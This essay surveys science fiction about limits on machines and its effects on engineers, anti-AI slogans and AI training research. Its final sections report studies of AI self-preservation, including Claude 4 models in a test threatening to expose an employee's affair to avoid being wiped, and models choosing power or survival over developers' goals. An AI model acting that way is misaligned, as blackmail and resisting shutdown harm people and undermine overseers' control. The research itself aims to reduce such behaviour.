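One example in a story is enough to prove that a rule can fail, but no story can prove that a rule works, because the rule would have to cope with every situation, including those the author never considered. This is a better reason than drama for writing about failures. If Asimov had published a story in which the Laws worked perfectly, readers would have learned only that he hadn't thought of a problem with them.

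A story reveals a weakness in a rule only if the failure follows from the rule itself, rather than from powers the author gives the machine. Engineers can learn nothing from the magical escape in *Destination: Void*, but Wintermute's method in *Neuromancer*, hiring people, would work against many real barriers. A weakness in a rule may also be unimportant. People sensibly keep using door locks even though burglars can pick most of them.

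Fiction can also follow a rule's effects on institutions. Ed Finn, who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that good science fiction imagines the traffic jam as well as the automobile. In *Dune*, the comparable side effect is that the ban on computers gives power to whoever controls the spice. Someone drafting a real ban could learn from this to ask who would gain a monopoly, but would need the history of actual prohibitions to judge how serious the problem was likely to be.

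One weakness of a novel as an experiment is that the same author decides what the machine does and how the people trying to control it respond. Avin's chapter discusses role-playing exercises, in which different people take opposing sides, so a player can try something the organisers hadn't expected. The chapter led to one such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*. Players still have to imagine how a superhuman machine would behave, as novelists do, but they can't decide how their opponents will respond.

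### SciFi-Benchmark

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, is the largest study of fictional machines. It covers 824 works, including 95 non-fiction books about science. The researchers used a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and to describe the key moments in each, what the machine did, and what else it could have done. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers.

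The model worked from memory and made mistakes. For example, it had Skynet launch its missiles to preserve life on the planet, when in the film Skynet is protecting itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a dilemma can be a useful test even if it doesn't match the plot. That is reasonable for testing an AI model, but the mistakes make the collection less reliable as a description of science fiction.

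Only 51 of the questions, with 264 answers, have human labels. These questions come from six works, including *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a work of philosophy. Three people judged whether each answer was desirable, and the main results use the 189 answers they all agreed on.

The machines' own decisions matched the human votes only 21.2% of the time. Choosing at random would have matched them much more often, because more than half of the votes on the full set of answers were favourable. Fictional machines therefore make bad decisions far more often than chance would produce, as expected when writers need a disaster and the researchers' model has selected works for the decisions in them.

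The researchers then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, to judge the same answers, and it agreed with the human votes on 79.4% of them. They also gave it various "constitutions", or written lists of principles, and asked whether each answer broke them. The best result was 95.8%, for Asimov's Three Laws after a language model had amended them once to remove ethical problems. In a second test, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

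| Rules given to the model | Agreement with human votes | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The rise from 79.4% isn't entirely due to the rules, because without a constitution the model had to say whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a rule. The amended Laws beat the originals by only nine answers out of 189. Judging answers on a list is also easier than acting well. HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, might still have judged the answers well.

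The second test, in which the researchers tampered with the model's values, is more relevant to human control. The amended Three Laws did best under normal conditions, but their score fell by more than half after the tampering. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that general principles depend on the model's own sense of what is good, while a specific rule, such as not leaving a fenced area, does not. Asimov's robots had the same weakness. But the constitution that held up best is more than 300,000 characters long, and few people would read it closely enough to know what they were agreeing to.

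The researchers also had a model label why fictional machines go wrong in about 13,000 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was misinterpreting instructions (14.8%), followed closely by sacrificing some people for a greater good (14.6%). Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. If the labels are roughly right, machines that turn on people to save themselves are less typical of the genre than their fame suggests.

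Gemini avoided such misunderstandings, but this doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that one of Bostrom's examples, a powerful AI that turns everything into paperclips because its makers told it to produce them, is unlikely. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a machine might understand that people don't want to become paperclips and turn them into paperclips anyway. This famous example had also probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

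### Other ways of counting

A different way of choosing works gives a friendlier picture. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and a writer from Japan's science fiction association to collect a varied and influential set of 115 fictional AIs, dating from 1912 to 2019. Two experts rated each AI on qualities such as consciousness, learning ability and friendliness to humans, and the researchers used the ratings to sort the AIs into four groups.

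| Group | Number | Example | Average friendliness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Asimov's robots | 0.84 |
| Buddy, such as a vehicle that works with people | 26 | HAL 9000 | 0.56 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Skynet, Wintermute | 0.82 |
| Machine, with little intelligence | 18 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 0.58 |

The overall average is about 0.73. This is compatible with the terrible decisions in SciFi-Benchmark, because a machine can be friendly and still do harm, as Williamson's extremely friendly humanoids do. But much of the difference probably comes from how the teams chose their cases, since one asked for notable decisions and the other for variety.

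Neither study recorded whether people had tried to limit a machine or whether the limit held, so neither shows how often fictional limits fail. Osawa and colleagues tried to score how independent each AI was from humans, but decided that independence didn't suit a single scale. Murderbot, for example, would be hard to place on one, because it can ignore its governor but has to hide that it can.

A third survey, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, sorts ideas about AI from 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming useless. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will stop needing one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the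 machines will rebel. Cave and Dihal think control links each hope to its fear. This may be why limits appear in so many stories, since an author can turn a hope into a fear by having the limit fail.

### Beyond English

Most of the major works about limits on machines are in English. The works of Čapek and the Strugatskys are exceptions. The Japanese study's sample is wider, but 107 of its 115 AIs come from Japan or the United States.

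Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) starts from the complaint that Hollywood dominates how people picture AI, even outside the English-speaking West. Its 25 chapters go region by region. Their topics include the evil robot and the funny robot in Soviet science fiction, the robots in the Indian film-maker Satyajit Ray's stories, Indigenous ideas of AI, and Japanese attempts to build robots "with heart".

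A wider sample would still be full of trouble, because Chinese and Soviet stories also need conflict. Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future* describes *Artificial Gods*, a collection of 14 Chinese stories in which AI may be a destroyer or an innocent creature. All of them involve worries about the future. Adding stories from more countries also wouldn't show how often real safeguards fail.

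Writers could bring their stories closer to existing technology. Walton finds that some of the best fiction about machine learning comes from China, including Chen Qiufan's stories in *AI 2041* (2021), which deal with subjects such as insurance algorithms and faked videos. The limits people would want on an insurance algorithm probably have little to do with rebellion.

A wider sample could also make people, rather than machines, seem to need restraining. In "Yat Madit" (2020), by the Ugandan writer Dilman Dila, a character approves of an AI because it uses a language nobody can understand, and "so it is beyond human manipulation". In *Colossus*, that independence would be the disaster. Williamson's inventor Sledge shared the hope of Dila's character when he sealed his computer against politicians and soldiers.

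## How the stories have affected engineers, public argument and AI models

Science fiction can change how people treat machines even when it is poor evidence about them. Engineers have tried to rewrite Asimov's laws, opponents of AI have taken a slogan from *Dune*, and companies train language models on text that includes plenty of science fiction. It's easy to show that the engineers and opponents know the stories, but much harder to show that they would have acted differently without them. The effect on language models is easier to study, at least in principle, because researchers can train two copies of a model on different text and compare the results.

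### Engineers and officials

Asimov's Three Laws have influenced engineers mostly by giving them something to disagree with. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed three replacements. First, people may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Second, a robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. Third, a robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and still satisfy the first two laws.

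Several of Asimov's plots would turn out better under these rules. The bullies in "The Bicentennial Man" couldn't order Andrew to take himself apart, because strangers in the street have no role that entitles them to give him orders. Speedy would hand his problem back to Powell and Donovan instead of circling the selenium pool for hours. The biggest change is that the first rule binds people rather than the robot, so someone is accountable for the decision to deploy it.

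British experts took the same approach a year later. Two research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, brought them together in September 2010. They thought Asimov's laws were wrong for real robots because the laws govern a robot's behaviour as if it were a person, when only its designers and users can be held to a law. Their five principles treat robots as products. Designers should make robots safe and secure, keep them within existing law as far as practicable, and never use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable users. It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot. Nobody should design one mainly to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". The anti-machinists of *Erewhon* made much the same exception during their civil war. The principles are only advice, with no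 inspectors or penalties to enforce them.

South Korea's robot ethics charter is a more famous example but a weaker one. In March 2007 the BBC reported that the commerce ministry was having five people, including a science fiction writer, draft a charter for makers and users of robots. The matter seemed urgent because another ministry expected every household to have a robot by 2020. The commerce ministry had announced a plan to write guidelines, which doesn't show that any manufacturer changed a robot, though people often cite the charter as a case of Asimov's laws becoming government policy.

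Google DeepMind has used Asimov's wording more directly in AutoRT, a system it described in January 2024, in which a language model suggests tasks for robots in office buildings. The model's instructions include a "Robot Constitution", partly inspired by the Three Laws, which begins with the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Narrower rules follow, such as a ban on tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. To keep people safe, the engineers relied on physical safeguards rather than this text. They made the robots stop if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a human supervisor with a physical off switch kept every working robot in sight. The switch was a sensible precaution because AutoRT's model only reads its constitution and may misapply it, whereas Asimov's robots can't think without their Laws. Google DeepMind later tested amended versions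 of the Laws in SciFi-Benchmark.

In *Reflecting on the Presence of Science Fiction Robots in Computing Literature* (2019), Omar Mubin and colleagues counted 121 mentions of fictional robots and judged 60 of them utopian, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. Only about one mention in six was dystopian, although fictional machines behave badly much more often than that in the scenes SciFi-Benchmark collected. Engineers may take the pleasant robots as models and ignore the rest. But people who find robots frightening are also less likely to become roboticists, which would produce the same pattern even if the stories influenced no one.

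Mentioning a story in a paper also doesn't show that the story influenced a design. A researcher can open a paper with a friendly robot from a film and then build what the grant application had already promised. Murphy and Woods's rules are better evidence of influence, because they follow the form of Asimov's and were written as a reply to them. Even so, most of what Murphy and Woods and the British group recommend is ordinary product safety and professional responsibility, which engineers had applied to bridges and aircraft long before.

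### The Butlerian Jihad as a slogan

Opponents of AI have used *Dune* differently, usually by quoting it with approval. They most often quote Mohiam's line about "other men with machines" enslaving people, which Popular Science noticed was going around social media again. The Indulgexpress feature *Did Dune Author Frank Herbert predict the AI boom* applies the line to the companies now spending heavily on AI, because whoever controls the technology has power over information. That fits the novel well, since Mohiam's complaint is about the people who own the machines.

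The commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind is a less precise guide. Settecase (2024), in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?*, points out that after Paul recites it, Mohiam says the scripture should have forbidden people to make a machine "to counterfeit a human mind". Mohiam's version suits chatbots better, because a language model can imitate a person's writing whether or not anything in it resembles a mind. It would also allow many useful machines, such as weather-prediction programs. Settecase answers the title's question with "kind of", and the essay's subtitle suggests it might be time to shun generative AI. Each person can choose whether to do that, whereas Herbert's crusaders destroyed everyone's computers.

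Others attach the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" to legislation. The podcast episode *Whither the Butlerian Jihad?* (CounterVortex, September 2026) welcomed the growing protests against AI and named Butler and Herbert as prophets of the present situation. It also mentioned US Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a law to pause work on "superintelligent" AI. Such a pause is a limit on capability that is meant to be temporary, whereas Herbert's commandment is a permanent ban that covers even pocket calculators.

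The slogan is also familiar on the political right, though not always welcome there. In Blaze Media's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, James Poulos reports that people have been asking since 2021 when the real jihad would start, and that some assumed Poulos supported it. Poulos strongly opposes it, for two main reasons. The first is that humanity in the story had to destroy the Earth with nuclear weapons to beat its machines, but that detail comes from the prequels, not from Frank Herbert's novels. The second, that real holy wars have a terrible record, is closer to Herbert's own concerns.

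McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, argues that people who use the slogan have misread the books. According to McBryde, the Jihad was a war on technocracy rather than technology, and it was followed by stagnation under a few great families and religious orders, including Mohiam's own. McBryde also cites the last mention of the Jihad in Herbert's novels, where a character realises that "mob motivation" drove it. McBryde is right that Herbert did not intend the Jihad as a model, but goes too far in claiming that the tools were never its target. The crusaders destroyed the machines, and even Leto II counts the machines among their targets.

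### A papal letter

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) about AI. McBryde describes Instagram and X users announcing that the Pope had finally declared the Butlerian Jihad. Futurism made a similar joke in its headline *The Pope Just Low Key Declared Holy War on Artificial Intelligence*.

The Pope had said that AI must be "disarmed". In a passage quoted in The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, the letter explains that disarming AI means preventing technology from dominating humanity, freeing it from monopolies and opening it to debate, and that it "does not mean rejecting technology". The letter also calls AI a valuable tool. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), whose Catholic author had seen posts from "Butlerian jihadists" reacting to the letter, concludes that the text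 is neither weak nor a jihad against thinking machines. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation, which also suggests that the letter was not meant as an attack on AI.

The people who called it a Jihad were right that the Pope and Mohiam share a complaint, but wrong about the remedy. Both object to a few people using machines to rule the rest. The Pope wants to break up that control and keep the machines, while Herbert's empire got rid of the machines and then let a few people monopolise the substitutes.

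### An arrest and a username

In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord. Muir's *Why is everyone trying to kill Sam Altman* traces the name to *Dune*. He has been accused but not convicted. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about his mental health.

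Before anyone had publicly identified a suspect, Séamas O'Reilly wrote in *Sam Altman isn't another bullshit artist* (2026) that "internet sleuths" had linked the attack to "Butlerian Jihad", which he described as an anti-AI movement. There doesn't seem to be an organisation of that name. The link probably came from the username, which within days was being described as a movement.

Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public server over about two years, and the group said none of them explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting.

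Goldman also presents a disagreement about who is responsible. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups critically, argues that talk of imminent human extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warns that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. Neither blames *Dune*. The fear stated in the essays that The Decoder attributes to the accused man is that AI will wipe out humanity, as advanced civilisations have wiped out weaker ones. Herbert's characters give other reasons for the Jihad, so although the username suggests he knew the phrase, it is very little evidence that the novels gave him the idea.

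Organised protesters seem mostly not to draw on Herbert's *Dune*. About 400 people marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July 2026. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) lists nine of the messages on their signs and banners, including "Survival over profits" and "Stop slop". None comes from *Dune*, though the list is only a selection. The organisers demanded only that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing development if all the others credibly do the same. This is much closer to the view of the professor in *Erewhon*, who thought that no manufacturer could safely stop alone, than to the religious ban in *Dune*.

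### *Dune: Part Three*

Denis Villeneuve's last *Dune* film, due in American cinemas on 18 December 2026, has brought more attention to Herbert's lines. Columns such as Villar's *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI* (2026) were already linking the film to those lines when the teaser came out. Tomatazos' *Timothée Chalamet opina sobre la IA* (2026) reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked Chalamet, the film's star, what he thought of AI, he recited the commandment. The magazine also said that nobody had used AI to make the film. Chalamet didn't ask for a law or a boycott, and he had an obvious reason to quote the commandment because he had a film to promote.

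*Dune: Part Three* may not support calls for a holy war. It adapts *Dune Messiah*, in which Paul has to live with what his followers have done in his name. According to KBC's *‘Dune: Part Three’ warns of messianism*, Villeneuve said at a press conference that Herbert wanted the series to warn against messianic figures and people who use religion as a weapon.

None of this coverage measures how many opponents of AI use the slogan or whether it has persuaded anyone. Most of the people who use it appear to have disliked AI already, and they mean different things by it. Its most visible effect is on how outsiders describe the opposition, so someone campaigning for a conditional pause now has to explain that it isn't a jihad.

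### Pretraining on good and bad machines

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further to be helpful and well behaved (post-training). If most of the pretraining documents about AI describe treacherous machines, a model that has been told it is an AI might predict that it will be treacherous and act that way. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

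Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* on four models that were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other documents from the same collection. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth.

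The researchers then gave the models imaginary situations and had them choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the goals of the AI designing it. The bad choice always offers the AI something useful, such as power or survival. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. They held back another 1,503 questions, with no matching documents, to test whether the models applied what they had learned to other situations.

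| Text used in training | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first and third models hadn't become villains but behaved almost as if they had no preference. The fourth clearly had a preference, and its results on the held-back questions show that it hadn't just memorised answers. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which is the best evidence here that existing text does some harm. Adding bad examples had much less effect than adding good ones, and no effect on the held-back questions.

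The advantage of the good documents lasted through post-training. When the researchers also told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fourth model made the bad choice 9% of the time and the first 34%. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later, although they also found that other ways of adding such documents caused lasting harm.

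Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. A model can pick the answer its examiners want and still act differently when given real work and tools.

### Stories written for Claude

Researchers at Anthropic took up the question because of a failure in one of their tests. In the test, a model reads a company's email and discovers that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

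Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that post-training had not prepared the models for this sort of situation. Most of its safety examples were conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own with access to tools. They think the model therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction, about how AIs behave. In support, they found that a model behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were playing somebody else.

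To change these expectations, the researchers had a language model write stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The stories were clearly fiction and weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it stayed calm or set a boundary. The researchers trained models on these stories and on documents explaining the constitution, then gave them some general conversation training. With a large, carefully made set of stories and documents, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. A separate experiment found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later rounds of training by trial and reward.

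A 19% blackmail rate is still alarming, and Anthropic also uses other methods to train its released models. In one, the model practises advising people who face ethical dilemmas, without any stories. A small set of these conversations worked as well on a group of related tests as a set 28 times larger that imitated the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining why an action was right usually taught more than just showing it. Stories may therefore work mainly because a narrator can give reasons. The researchers say they don't know whether the themes they chose were necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

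### Why neither study isolates novels

*Alignment Pretraining* changed much more of the training data than the fiction. Its filter removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including technical papers and news about AI as well as novels. The added documents were all written by language models and included research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. The results show that text about AI affects a model's choices, but not how much of the effect comes from novels, so safety researchers' descriptions of deceitful machines could be doing as much harm as stories such as *Colossus*.

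The Anthropic study added new stories without removing old ones, so it doesn't show that old stories caused the bad behaviour. Good stories could correct bad expectations wherever those came from. Threatening to reveal an affair is also a familiar plot in thrillers about human beings, so the model may have learned it from them rather than from stories about robots. The fall from 65% to 19% reflects the combined effect of the stories and the documents about the constitution. Stories alone also reduced bad behaviour, so fiction can change a model, but a company had ordered these stories for that purpose.

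A better experiment would train one model without fiction about AI, another without non-fiction about AI, and a third on everything, then compare them. Each of the main runs in *Alignment Pretraining* took roughly 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which a large company could easily afford. Deciding what to remove would be harder. HAL 9000 probably appears in training data more often in reviews, jokes and fan pages than in Arthur C. Clarke's novel, so removing the novel would leave most of the text about HAL in place.

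Somebody would also have to decide which stories count as bad examples. Murderbot disables its governor and hides this from its owner for years, which most developers would consider a serious failure, yet it uses its freedom to protect people. A filter for hostile machines would miss Williamson's humanoids, which never stop trying to help, but a model that copied them would be a disaster.

The two studies support each other on one point. Separate groups, using different models and tests, both improved behaviour by adding examples of good AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding those examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. If that holds for larger models, developers have little reason to exclude science fiction from training data.
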